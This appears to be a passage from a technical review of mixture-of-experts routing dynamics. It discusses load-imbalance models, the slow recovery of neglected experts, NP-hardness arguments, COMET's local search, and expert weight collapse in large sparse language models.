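Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the loop to two experts with one score each. At every step, a softmax with temperature $T$ turns the scores into probabilities, and the router draws an expert at random. The drawn expert's score rises by an amount proportional to $a$, the strength of the reinforcement, while both scores decay towards zero at a rate $\gamma$. When the steps are small, the difference $y$ between the scores follows

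$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a \tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h$$

The $\tanh$ term equals the first expert's share of the tokens minus the second's, and $h$ is any constant advantage of the first expert.

With no such advantage, an even split is stable only if $a$ is at most $2\gamma T$. Above that value, any small lead grows, and there are two stable states, one favouring each expert. If $\gamma$ and $T$ are both 1, the threshold is $a = 2$. At $a = 3$ the leading expert ends up with 93 percent of the tokens, and at $a = 4$ with 98 percent.

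The lead is then hard to reverse. Suppose that $a = 4$ and the first expert leads. We give the second a constant advantage and gradually increase it from zero. The first expert keeps at least 85 percent of the tokens until the advantage reaches about 1.07, when the load suddenly switches to the second. Removing the advantage doesn't switch it back. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. In Kiselev's simulations of a router that processes tokens in batches, the load also followed different paths as the advantage rose and fell.

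With $N$ experts, the even split becomes unstable at $a = N\gamma T$. This threshold rises with $N$, but it describes only the response to small disturbances, so it doesn't show that larger layers are safer. With eight experts, $\gamma = T = 1$ and $a = 5$, the even split is stable because 5 is below 8. The same equations have another stable state in which one expert receives about 94 percent of the tokens. Which of these states the layer settles into depends on how lopsided it is at the start.

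Kiselev models load balancing as negative feedback that reduces the effective reinforcement. At $a = 4$ with two experts, feedback of strength 2 is just enough to eliminate the lopsided states.

The model reinforces an expert whenever it is selected, even if its output is bad. The model's scores also don't depend on the input, so it can't represent experts that specialize. Nobody has measured $a$ and $\gamma$ in a large training run, so we can't use the formula to determine which side of the tipping point a real router is on.

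Kiselev also trained small top-1 models with a straight-through estimator. On images of handwritten digits, a fixed bias towards one of two experts made the load uneven and lowered test accuracy, and a balancing loss reduced both effects. Each expert had an inner layer only four units wide. Kiselev notes that a wide expert could solve the task alone, so collapse would hardly affect accuracy. The top-1 models also had regions in which one expert received no inputs and balance was much harder to restore than the smooth equation predicts.

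### Why a small probability grows slowly

In Kiselev's model, scores decay towards balance on their own. In real training, unless weight decay or load balancing helps, a neglected expert can recover only through the gradient of the prediction loss. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, calculate how long this recovery takes when a softmax weights all the experts.

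Take two experts, and let $p$ be the probability of the one that has become the better choice. The softmax slows its recovery twice. The loss hardly depends on an expert with almost no weight, so the gradient on the scores contains a factor $p(1-p)$. The resulting change in the scores then changes the probability by another factor of $p(1-p)$. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

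where $\Delta$ is the expert's advantage, meaning the rate at which the loss falls as probability moves to it from the other expert. With $\Delta = 1$, the probability rises at a rate of 0.125 when $p$ is one half and about 0.0002 when $p$ is 0.01.

To leading order, recovery from a small probability $\varepsilon$ takes a time of $1/(2\varepsilon)$, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps. That is 50 units from a probability of 0.01 and 500 from 0.001. The expert needs about 450 of those 500 units to get from 0.001 to 0.01. With only one softmax factor, as in methods that update the probabilities in proportion to their size, recovery would take $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or 4.6 and 6.9 units from the same starting points.

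With more experts, recovery also depends on what happens among the others. Let $x$ be the neglected expert's probability, $w_k$ expert $k$'s share of the remaining probability, and $g_k$ the slope of the loss as expert $k$ gains probability, so that a lower value is better. Write $\bar g$ for the average of the other experts' slopes, weighted by $w_k$. Xu and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\Big[\Lambda + x\big(1+\textstyle\sum_k w_k^2\big)\Delta\Big], \qquad \Lambda = \sum_k w_k^2\,(g_k - \bar g)$$

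where $\Delta$ is now $\bar g$ minus the neglected expert's own slope. The term with $\Delta$ contains an extra factor of $x$, so when $x$ is tiny, $\Lambda$ dominates, and $\Lambda$ doesn't depend on how good the neglected expert is.

Suppose the two other experts hold 70 and 30 percent of the remaining probability. If the dominant one has a slope of 1 and the other 0, then $\Lambda$ is 0.084, and the neglected expert's probability initially grows by about 8 percent per time unit. It grows because the dominant expert performs badly and its score falls. If we exchange the two slopes, $\Lambda$ becomes −0.084 and the neglected expert's probability initially shrinks at the same rate, even if that expert would be the best of the three. The decline may not last, because $\Lambda$ approaches zero as the dominant expert takes over the other's share.

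The general theorem applies whenever the bracket stays between two fixed multiples of $x^\alpha$ throughout the recovery. The recovery time then grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if $\alpha$ is 0 and as $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$ if $\alpha$ is positive. With two experts, $\Lambda$ is always zero, so a steady advantage gives $\alpha = 1$ and the slow times above. With more experts, recovery may be slow or fast, depending on the other experts.

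This theory doesn't fully describe top-k training, because its formulas assume that every expert runs and contributes to the gradient. With top-k routing, a token gives an unselected expert no useful gradient, though other tokens can still raise or lower that expert's score through the shared router weights.

Adam also changes the calculation because it rescales gradients, so consistently small ones still produce steps of ordinary size. This may cancel much of one softmax factor. But the scaling for a row of the router depends on the gradients from all tokens, so larger gradients from other tokens can still outweigh a tiny gradient from one token.

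An expert also doesn't need a large probability to run. In a layer with 128 experts, the average probability is about 0.0078, so an expert with a probability of 0.01 could well be among the top eight.

Router scores that grow too large can slow the router's learning even at the start of training. Dhir and colleagues analyze the infinite-width limit and find that, under the standard way of scaling parameters, router scores diverge after a single training step. The gates then saturate and the router's gradient vanishes. Dhir and colleagues derive an alternative scaling that prevents this.

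### When the experts learn too

This calculation has so far kept the experts fixed, and in that case concentration can be optimal. In one example, Xu and colleagues use three experts that output the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a target of (0.35, −0.2). The third expert only pulls the output away from the target, so its ideal probability is zero. Of 600 random starts, 578 had concentrated on the other two experts by the end of the simulation.

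The outcome changes if the experts can learn. Xu and colleagues prove that when all experts freely adjust their outputs towards a common target under squared error, the error decays exponentially, the scores converge to finite values, and every expert ends with a positive probability (an interior limit). If the experts learn slowly, the router first concentrates almost as it would with fixed experts, so concentration can last a long time without ever becoming complete.

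This is only weak reassurance, because the neglected expert may never recover. Once the error disappears, so does the gradient on the scores, and the router stops changing even if the expert's probability is still low. The guaranteed minimum probability can also be tiny. For two experts with equal initial probabilities, an initial error of 1, and an initial matrix of expert outputs with norm 1, the theorem guarantees each expert a probability of at least 0.000006 if the experts learn as fast as the router. If they learn ten times more slowly, the guaranteed minimum falls to about $10^{-52}$.

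Language-model training also violates the main assumption. Its tokens have many different targets, and the loss never reaches zero because no model can predict text perfectly. The router's scores can therefore keep moving in either direction.

### A recovery experiment in a Transformer

Xu and colleagues also tested recovery in a language model with six layers, eight experts per layer and top-2 routing. They trained it on news text without load balancing, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam. After about 30,000 steps, they suppressed one expert in each of the four middle layers for 1,024 steps. They then shifted each expert's router score so that its average probability was 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04.

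From each of these states, they trained two copies of the model on the same data. One copy trained normally. In the other, they changed the router's gradient on the news category in which the suppressed expert had the highest probability. They replaced the gradients for that expert and its strongest competitor with the average of the two, so these articles no longer directly favoured either. They counted an expert as recovered once its average probability was at least 0.05 at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart.

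| Setting | Seeds | Mean recovery time, normal | Added delay (95% interval) | Recovered, normal | Recovered, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on tokens per expert | 16 | 796 steps | 44 steps (31 to 58) | 44.5% | 35.9% |
| Limited expert capacity | 8 | 811 steps | 59 steps (40 to 81) | 40.6% | 32.0% |

In these means, any run that hadn't recovered by step 1,024 counts as taking 1,024 steps. Differences between experts in the router's gradient do speed up recovery, but judging by the recovery rates, most of the experts that recovered under normal training would have done so without these differences. Xu and colleagues chose the capped mean after seeing the recovery curves, though the delay was in the same direction at the three other probability thresholds they tried.

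In the normally trained copies with no token limit, 11 percent of experts recovered when they started at a probability of 0.005, and 86 percent when they started at 0.04. This fits with small probabilities growing slowly, but it does not confirm the $1/(2\varepsilon)$ law. Measured in log-odds, the scale on which router scores act, an expert starting at 0.005 has ten times as far to go as one starting at 0.04, so it would take longer even under the faster, logarithmic recovery.

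A related test suggests that neglect is often reversible. Xu and colleagues stopped suppressing experts in some copies of the model and kept suppressing them in others. Within 1,024 steps, 24 of 32 released experts recovered without a token limit and 29 of 32 recovered with one, while none of the experts still being suppressed did.

However, the experts in the main experiment had trained for almost 30,000 steps, so they were already useful when they came back into use. An expert that has received no tokens since the start still has its random weights, and the router is unlikely to select it. Load balancing can send it tokens to train on, but balancing acts on totals. Xu and colleagues point out that these totals can be even while each input remains concentrated on a few experts.

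### Is expert selection NP-hard?

*COMET* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) uses computational complexity to argue that routers get stuck. It states that expert selection is "known to be NP-hard", and that first-order methods therefore rely heavily on their starting point. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem exactly in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. *COMET* cites no proof that expert selection is NP-hard, and whether it is depends on which problem the term refers to. To escape poor starts, the paper proposes a search over the order of the experts.

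Selecting the highest scores for one token is easy because it only requires sorting. For the case where each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) formulates the assignment as a linear programme, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. Su and Liu (2026) prove in *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* that top-k routing with rescaled weights is the closest approximation to the router's full softmax that uses only $k$ experts, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. The selection step therefore follows the router's scores accurately, but those scores may be poor.

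Choosing the $k$ experts whose combined outputs best reproduce a target is harder. Su and Liu identify this with sparse subset selection, which is NP-hard. Suppose the target is (1, 1, 0) and three experts output (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). The third expert matches the target best on its own, so a method that ranks experts individually would include it when choosing two. Even with the best weights, any pair that includes it leaves a squared error of at least 0.44, while the first two experts reproduce the target exactly. Individual ranking works if the experts' outputs all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. But subset selection assumes that we know the target and every expert's output. A sparse router has neither, so it lacks the necessary information however long it searches.

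*Optimal Expert Selection for Distributed Mixture-of-Experts at the Wireless Edge* (2025) also gives a hardness proof, but for the task of choosing among experts on separate devices to save energy while keeping the total score high enough. The result applies to running a model under an energy budget, not to training a router with gradient descent.

The problem that matters for training is to choose the routes and the experts together. Ibrahim and colleagues write it as

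$$\min_{E_1,\dots,E_N,\,g}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y)} \ell\Big(y,\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)\Big) \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights } g_i(x) \text{ for each } x$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\ell$ is the loss on each.

A special case shows that this problem is NP-hard. In this case, $k = 1$, each expert outputs a constant vector, and the task is to reproduce the input with the smallest squared error. The best router sends each input to the nearest constant, and linear scores with a bias term can do this. Training then amounts to k-means clustering, which is NP-hard.

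A poor start can also persist in k-means clustering. The usual algorithm alternately assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points. Suppose the points form three equally large, tight groups around 0, 10 and 20. If two centres start near 0 and the third at 15, the groups at 10 and 20 stay assigned to the third centre, while the other two split the group at 0. Moving one of those two to 10 would remove most of the error, but small steps cannot get it there.

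Yet in practice k-means usually finds good clusters when users run it from several random starts or spread out the initial centres. NP-hardness concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case, while engineers need only a low loss on the data they have. Training an ordinary dense network to its exact optimum is also NP-hard in general, so this difficulty isn't specific to sparse models. To show that typical training gets stuck, researchers would need to find that runs from different starts end with clearly different losses, or that better routes exist than the ones used in finished models.

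### What the convergence theorems cover

Gradient training provably reaches a good solution for some mixtures of experts. *Guided by the Experts* analyses a student network that learns from data generated by a teacher mixture. If the student is moderately larger than it needs to be, training recovers the teacher's parameters, and the experts' learning guides the router's. Once the redundant units are pruned, further training reaches the global optimum. A poor start does not persist here, but the student uses soft routing, so every expert receives a gradient on every input.

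Sparse routing can slow training even when training doesn't get stuck. *Rethinking Convergence in MoE Training* finds that running more experts per token can speed up optimisation, up to a point. More active experts also mean more computation per step, so there is an optimal number for a fixed computing budget. This result concerns only how fast training converges and doesn't show whether the resulting routes are good.

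Gradient noise is one possible explanation for the slowdown. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* gives an approximate model in which the best learning rate falls and the best batch size rises as the share of active experts falls. The batch size rises less than proportionally because the parameters that all tokens share still get gradients from the whole batch. The model assumes balanced routing, so it does not describe what happens to an expert that the router has begun to select less often than the others.

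The similarity between experts also matters. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studies how accurately data can identify the individual experts in a mixture. Let $\Delta_{\text{sep}}$ be the average difference between the two most similar experts' outputs. As the experts become more alike, the error bound for a dense mixture of $N$ experts grows as $\Delta_{\text{sep}}^{-(2N-2)}$. For top-k routing with $k$ of at least 2, it grows as $\Delta_{\text{sep}}^{-(2k-2)}$, because only $k$ experts overlap on any input. With eight experts, halving the separation multiplies the dense bound by 16,384 and the top-2 bound by 4. With top-1 routing, the bound for the selected expert doesn't depend on separation.

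Hard routing might therefore make it easier to tell experts apart, even though it makes good routes harder to find. This is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' lower bound, under which sparsity doesn't reduce the data needed for prediction, because that bound covers fitting all the experts and allows them to be well separated. Nguyen and colleagues prove upper bounds but have not shown that the exponents are the best possible. Their sparse bounds also cover each expert only on inputs where it is active. Both groups' results assume a procedure that finds the best fit.

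None of these theorems covers how large models are usually trained, with Adam updating the experts and a top-k router ($k > 1$) together under load balancing.

| Result | Assumptions | Difference in top-k language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| *BRANCH-MoE*: progress depends on use | fixed router | router and experts change together |
| Kiselev: tipping point | two experts, random selection, scores independent of the input | many experts, highest scores selected separately for each token |
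| Xu and colleagues: recovery times | all experts in the gradient, plain gradient descent, separate scores for each input | no gradient for unselected experts, Adam, shared router weights |
| Xu and colleagues: interior limit | one target, squared error that can reach zero | many targets, loss that stays above zero |
| Dhir and colleagues: symmetry breaking | infinitely wide layers | finite layers |
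| *Guided by the Experts*: convergence | soft routing, data from a teacher mixture | hard routing, natural text |
| Nguyen and colleagues: expert separation | Gaussian noise, known number of experts, global best fit | no known true experts, no guarantee of a global best fit |

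## Experiments on initialisation and early training

### Searching for a better pairing

COMET argues that gradient training gets stuck because expert selection is a combinatorial problem, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on a small recommender model. They trained the model on 200,000 records from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, to predict whether a user would watch a film and how the user would rate it. Its mixture-of-experts layer had 16 experts of about 66,000 parameters each, with $k = 2$. They trained every version from 100 random starts, with and without a local search meant to improve poor starts.

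Normally the router's first output is the weight for expert 1, its second the weight for expert 2, and so on. The local search lets training change these pairings. It multiplies the gate weights $g(x)$ by a matrix $P$ that reorders them:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(P\,g(x)\big)_j\,E_j(x)$$

Sixteen experts can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and gradient descent can't move between these orderings in small steps. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore start with a soft version of $P$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. They compute it with the Sinkhorn procedure, which takes a table of positive numbers and rescales the rows and columns in turn until all the sums are 1. For example, a table with rows (4, 1) and (2, 2) converges to (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). The table's entries are exponentials of learned numbers, and dividing those numbers by a low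 temperature before taking the exponentials pushes the results closer to 0 or 1. With a temperature of 0.1, the learned numbers in this example give entries of 0.999 and 0.001.

The soft matrix trains together with the router and the experts for the first 5 of 10 epochs (passes through the data). The procedure then rounds it to a true reordering, which stays fixed for the last 5.

The paper's own router, also called COMET, replaces top-k selection with $k$ decision trees whose leaves are the experts. At each fork, a linear function of the input determines what share of the input goes left. A smooth step function makes that share exactly 0 or 1 once the input is far enough from the threshold. Early in training, every input reaches every expert, so every expert gets a gradient. A penalty on forks that send an input both ways soon reduces each tree to one expert per input.

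| Router | Mean test loss | With local search | Spread between starts, without and with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random assignment of users to experts | 57.434 | 57.000 | 0.25 and 0.37 |
| Top-k | 53.345 | 53.140 | 0.33 and 0.31 |
| COMET | 52.034 | 52.017 | 0.07 and 0.05 |

The random start clearly affects the top-k router's loss more than COMET's, although even for top-k the spread is only 0.6 percent of the loss. Losses are in hundredths. The spreads are standard deviations, calculated by multiplying the reported standard errors by ten, the square root of the number of starts.

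### Escape from a trap, or a better draw?

The local search lowered the average top-k loss by 0.205, which is unlikely to be chance with 100 starts. It is weaker evidence that the ordinary runs were trapped, because a search can gain simply by picking a good random start. Before training, the experts and the router's rows are all random, so reordering them produces another, equally likely random start. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, training from two starts and keeping the better model would lower the average by about 0.19, nearly as much as the local search did, though the search takes much less compute than a second run.

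If trapped runs had been rescued, the worst runs should also have improved the most, narrowing the spread between runs. The spread hardly changed for top-k routing and grew for the fixed assignment.

While the matrix $P$ is soft, it spreads each gate weight over several experts, so more than $k$ of them run and receive a gradient. Some of the gain may therefore come from these extra gradients in the first five epochs, whichever pairing the search ended with. The runs were also short, at most about 3,900 steps over ten epochs, and the learning rate was half the lowest value that Ibrahim and colleagues allowed in their main MovieLens experiments. Runs with poor starts might have caught up if trained for longer.

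The COMET router's lead over top-k is much larger, at 1.31, which is four times the top-k spread. Lucky starting weights would almost never close that gap. This suggests that the smoother gradient, or the early phase in which all experts run, mattered more than the initial pairing.

In the main experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues ran 500 tuning trials for each router, selected the 25 with the lowest validation loss, and averaged their test losses. The recommender datasets combine two tasks, and the number in brackets is the weight on the first, predicting whether the user will watch, read or rate the item.

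| Dataset | Top-k | Top-k with local search | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books (0.1) | 247.87 ± 0.17 | 247.88 ± 0.14 | 240.79 ± 0.14 |
| Books (0.9) | 74.78 ± 0.03 | 74.86 ± 0.03 | 73.62 ± 0.03 |
| MovieLens (0.1) | 76.52 ± 0.04 | 75.12 ± 0.04 | 73.91 ± 0.04 |
| MovieLens (0.9) | 41.83 ± 0.02 | 41.74 ± 0.02 | 40.76 ± 0.02 |
| Jester, jokes (0.1) | 68.38 ± 0.05 | 68.00 ± 0.07 | 67.12 ± 0.04 |
| Jester, jokes (0.9) | 21.958 ± 0.007 | 21.961 ± 0.006 | 21.946 ± 0.005 |
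| MultiFashionMNIST, clothing images | 33.82 ± 0.09 | 33.62 ± 0.08 | 33.70 ± 0.09 |
| CelebA, faces | 34.48 ± 0.24 | 34.54 ± 0.23 | 33.96 ± 0.15 |
| Digits | 17.46 ± 0.09 | 17.29 ± 0.08 | 17.19 ± 0.06 |
| MultiMNIST, overlapping digits | 6.84 ± 0.05 | 6.70 ± 0.08 | 6.48 ± 0.07 |

Local search clearly helped top-k routing in one MovieLens setting and helped a little in five other settings. It made no difference or slightly worsened results on Books, on CelebA and in one Jester setting. If poor pairings were a general trap for top-k routers, the benefit should be more consistent. COMET beat plain top-k in all ten settings, though sometimes by less than the error bars. DSelect-k, an earlier smooth router, matched COMET in the first MovieLens setting.

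Ibrahim and colleagues also claim that local search reduces the tuning needed. They drew random subsets of the 500 MovieLens trials and counted how many trials each router needed to reach a given loss. For top-k routing, they report a saving of 20 to 100 times in the text but 3 to 100 times in the figure caption, which is the range they give in the text for fixed random assignment. Even a threefold saving would be useful to an engineer who can run hundreds of trials, but a laboratory that trains a large language model once cannot pick the best of hundreds of full-scale runs.

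Another reason these results may not carry over to language models is that the later layers of the recommender model receive only what has passed through the experts. In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it, so later layers can compensate for a weak mixture-of-experts layer or learn to ignore it. The paper's only language experiment converts BERT into a mixture of experts and compares COMET with fixed random assignment, so it provides no evidence about top-k routing.

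### The load before training starts

Before training, how evenly a router distributes tokens across experts depends on how similar the token vectors are. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick study this initial load in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*. A random router spreads tokens across the experts if their vectors point in many directions, but if the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the same few experts get the highest scores for almost every token.

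With two experts and random router weights, the chance that two tokens go to the same expert is $1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors. This chance is 50 percent for unrelated vectors, 63 percent at a similarity of 0.4, and 86 percent at 0.9. The size of the router's initial weights doesn't affect it, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

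Token vectors tend to become more alike with depth in an untrained Transformer because attention keeps mixing the tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that depth scaling, which multiplies each layer's contribution by $1/\sqrt{L}$ in a model with $L$ layers, improves the initial balance. Engineers already use it to stabilise training. If each of 32 layers adds an independent vector as long as the token's original one, the original accounts for only 3 percent of the final vector's expected squared length. With depth scaling it accounts for half, so the differences between tokens survive better.

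Training can make the router almost insensitive to what the tokens have in common. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, proved this for a simplified balancing loss and random token vectors that share one direction. When the loss is close to its minimum, the shared direction adds almost the same amount to every expert's score, so it barely affects which experts are selected. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model trained with a balancing loss, they found that the token vectors kept growing more similar after layer 11 while the router scores did not. They found no such suppression of the shared direction in two models trained without that loss. Training can therefore partly correct a poor initial balance without needing a gradient for the unselected experts.

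The router may not need to learn. *Self-Routing* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Fan, Messmer and Jaggi that a model can route effectively through a fixed random router, because the rest of the network learns to produce token vectors that suit it. If token vectors can adapt to random router weights, starting from those weights cannot do much lasting harm to routing.

### How the optimiser can unbalance the first layer

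Wang and colleagues also found that Muon, an optimiser that many recent open models use in place of AdamW, preserved the initial balance better. Like AdamW, Muon is a first-order method, but it treats each weight matrix as a whole. It adjusts a running average of the matrix's gradient so that the update is equally strong in all the directions it covers. As a result, the router's row for a rarely used expert moves about as far as the row for a busy one.

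In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, Hernanz (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter model on mathematical text with no load balancing, using one seed. Over the first 1,000 steps, expert use became uneven with AdamW and stayed more even with Muon. The exception was the first layer in the runs without depth scaling, where expert use was about equally uneven with both optimisers.

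Hernanz examined that layer more closely, using language models with 55 million and 108 million active parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer had 32 experts, with $k = 4$ and a load-balancing bias. For each seed, the compared runs began with the same weights and processed the same batches, so any difference came from the setting Hernanz changed. The table gives averages over three seeds of the smaller model. The overload is the busiest expert's load as a multiple of an even share, and it cannot exceed 8. It is averaged over roughly the first 760 steps after a 500-step warm-up.

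| Optimiser | Final validation loss | Similarity of the first router's inputs | Early overload in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.253 | 0.07 | 1.14 |
| Muon | 3.175 | 0.41 | 4.06 |
| Muon, with AdamW for the routers | 3.177 | 0.39 | 6.63 |
| Muon at half the learning rate | 3.166 | 0.40 | 1.73 |

The similarity between token vectors was low at step 100 and passed 0.2 after about 300 steps, so the initial weights did not determine it. Once the vectors shared a direction, every token had some preference for the same experts. The experts' biases could cancel this preference only slowly, because each bias moves by 0.001 per step. The gap between two biases therefore grows by at most 0.002 per step, and a gap of 0.8 takes at least 400 steps to build.

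Hernanz confirmed the cause of the early overload by subtracting each batch's average token vector from the first router's input. The overload fell to between 1.11 and 1.16, but the loss after 3,000 steps changed by less than 0.0013 at every seed. Correcting the router's extremely lopsided early routes therefore hardly affected how well the model predicted text. The overload would matter more in a system that spreads its experts over many processors or, unlike Hernanz's models, limits how many tokens each expert accepts.

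Hernanz had expected Muon to weaken the self-reinforcing loop, because it gives each expert's matrices updates of about the same size however many tokens the expert processes. In these runs, the correlation between an expert's load and the size of its update did fall, from 0.38 to 0.02. But the first layer still became less balanced, because the imbalance came mainly from what the tokens had in common rather than from busy experts learning faster.

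The explanation is still incomplete. When Hernanz used Muon only for the routed experts, token similarity rose only to 0.15, but the bias had to correct the routing even more than with Muon throughout. The skew also lasted longer in the larger model. Near the end of training, the busiest expert in that model's first mixture-of-experts layer still received 2.2 to 2.8 times its even share with Muon, compared with 1.07 times with AdamW.

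The seed affected the imbalance much more than the loss. In Hernanz's first three-seed comparison, Muon raised the early overload by 1.5 to 4.6, depending on the seed, while its advantage in loss stayed between 0.062 and 0.086. Hernanz's seed also sets the order of the training data, so the differences between seeds don't come from the initial weights alone.

In *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) describe sensitivity to random seeds as a known problem of top-k routing. They report that their router, which replaces hard selection with a smooth weighting, did not collapse at any seed in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. But a router that never collapses can still produce models whose quality varies between seeds, and results for a new router don't measure how much ordinary top-k models vary.

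### Experts that shrink while everything looks healthy

In the first layer of Hernanz's models, the imbalance was obvious but barely affected the loss. By contrast, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that in models of 60 and 180 billion parameters, some layers' experts did almost nothing even though the training loss fell normally and the load became even.

The 60-billion-parameter model has 31 mixture-of-experts layers, each with one shared expert, which processes every token, and 768 routed experts, of which 8 process any given token. Jin and colleagues trained the model on about 280 billion tokens with AdamW. In the lower layers, the routed experts' weights grew at first and then shrank, in some cases to less than a tenth of their initial size, while the shared experts stayed normal. The first mixture-of-experts layer was the worst affected. Switching off all the routed experts in an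 affected layer of the finished model barely changed the model's quality.

To see why the weights shrink, consider how AdamW updates a weight $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta \;-\; \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, and $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. Because AdamW divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$, small and large gradients normally produce steps of similar size. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. The factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero.

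If a weight's gradient is steady at $10^{-6}$, $\epsilon$ hardly matters. At $10^{-10}$, the denominator is almost entirely $\epsilon$, and the step is about 1 percent of its normal size, but weight decay continues at full strength. With the $\lambda$ of 0.1 that Jin and colleagues used, an average learning rate of 0.00026 over their 90,000 steps would shrink a weight tenfold if it received no other updates.

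Sparsity makes tiny gradients more likely. With an even load, each routed expert processes 1 token in 96, but its gradient is averaged over the whole batch. The shrinking also reinforces itself, because smaller weights produce smaller gradients. An expert of this type multiplies the effects of three weight matrices, so when all three shrink tenfold, its output shrinks roughly a thousandfold. The gradient for each matrix depends on the other two, so it shrinks about a hundredfold.

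Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ kept the weights from collapsing, as did using Muon. Muon's own small constant applies to a whole matrix at once, so for these experts its usual value of $10^{-7}$ is comparable to about $10^{-11}$ in AdamW. But scores on downstream tasks did not improve correspondingly, and Hernanz notes that switching off the lower-layer experts still made little difference in Jin and colleagues' Muon model. The shrinking weights were therefore mostly a symptom of the rest of the network having learned to do without these experts, which left little gradient from the prediction loss to improve them.

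In this failure, the experts received their share of the tokens and a gradient from each token, but the gradients were tiny. This is a different cause from the missing gradient of top-k selection. A better gradient for unselected experts might not help if the loss hardly depends on the layer's output.

The usual measurements can't detect the problem. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) counts an expert as starved if it gets less than 5 percent of an even share of the tokens. In its four largest mixture-of-experts runs, the number of starved experts fell to nearly zero early on and stayed there. That is good evidence against starvation, but it doesn't rule out the problem, because Jin and colleagues' model had it without starved experts.

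Li, Jin and colleagues, an overlapping group, found a related weakness in models of about 50 billion parameters with 512 experts. In the early layers, tokens can be spread evenly over experts that all do much the same thing. They suggest comparing the highest router score with the lowest one selected. If the two are nearly tied, the router scores its chosen experts, and the ones just below them, about the same. They also add up each expert's gate weights instead of counting its tokens, a distinction Shazeer and colleagues had already made in their two balancing losses in 2017. With AdamW, Li and colleagues found weak specialisation mainly in the early layers and domination by a few experts mainly in the later ones.

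### A temporary loss for the first layer

According to Jin and colleagues, the first few thousand steps largely determine which layers develop useful experts. The upper layers train at the same time as the lower ones, and if they learn to predict text without the lower experts' output, the gradient reaching those experts shrinks and they have difficulty recovering later.

This need not conflict with the Transformer experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which most suppressed experts recovered. Those experts had been useful before they were suppressed, whereas a whole layer of experts in Jin and colleagues' model never became important to the layers above it.

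One remedy is to give the first mixture-of-experts layer its own prediction task. For a short time at the start of training, researchers pass its output directly to the part of the model that turns vectors into next-token predictions, and add the resulting loss to the main one. The upper layers cannot reduce this extra loss, so the lower layers must learn something useful. The upper layers can then start to rely on what the lower layers have learned, which keeps a gradient flowing to the early experts after the extra loss is removed.

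Jin and colleagues applied the extra loss to the 180-billion-parameter model for 4,000 of its 135,000 training steps. The experts' weights did not collapse, and both validation loss and load balance improved. Scores rose by 2.8 points on MMLU and by 4.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test.

This result is the strongest evidence so far that early training can have a lasting effect on a large sparse model, because a change confined to the first 3 percent of the steps made a clear difference at the end. It doesn't isolate the effect of routing, though. The extra loss also trains the attention blocks, the shared expert and the token vectors that feed the first router, and any of these could account for part of the gain. The result also contradicts the view that first-order methods cannot find better solutions, since gradient descent found one once the loss directly trained the early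 layers to be useful.

Some developers avoid the problem by not training a router in the lowest layers. Hernanz's survey of recent designs mentions DeepSeekMoE, whose first layer is dense because the load there took longer to balance. In its first three mixture-of-experts layers, DeepSeek-V4 assigns each token to experts by a fixed rule that depends only on the token's identity. A dense first layer doesn't fully solve the problem, which appeared in the next layer of Jin and colleagues' 60-billion-parameter model and of Hernanz's models, all of which had a dense first layer.

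### Hidden patterns in released models

Jin and colleagues also audited open models from other developers and found collapsed layers in Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5-pro and in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. In Qwen3.8-Max, two large blocks of layers also resembled each other, which might mean that the developers had extended the model by copying layers. These models perform well, so a collapsed layer doesn't prevent a model from being useful, but it probably wastes some of the parameters and computation. We can't tell from the audit how good the models would have been with working experts in those layers.

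In some layers of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the audit found that the balancing bias excluded the router's first choice for more than 70 percent of tokens and occasionally promoted experts that the router had ranked below 400th. According to Hernanz, the audit found similar layers in Kimi K2 and GLM-5, both trained with Muon. It found almost none in DeepSeek-V3, trained with AdamW, or in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also trained with Muon, so the optimiser alone can't explain the difference.

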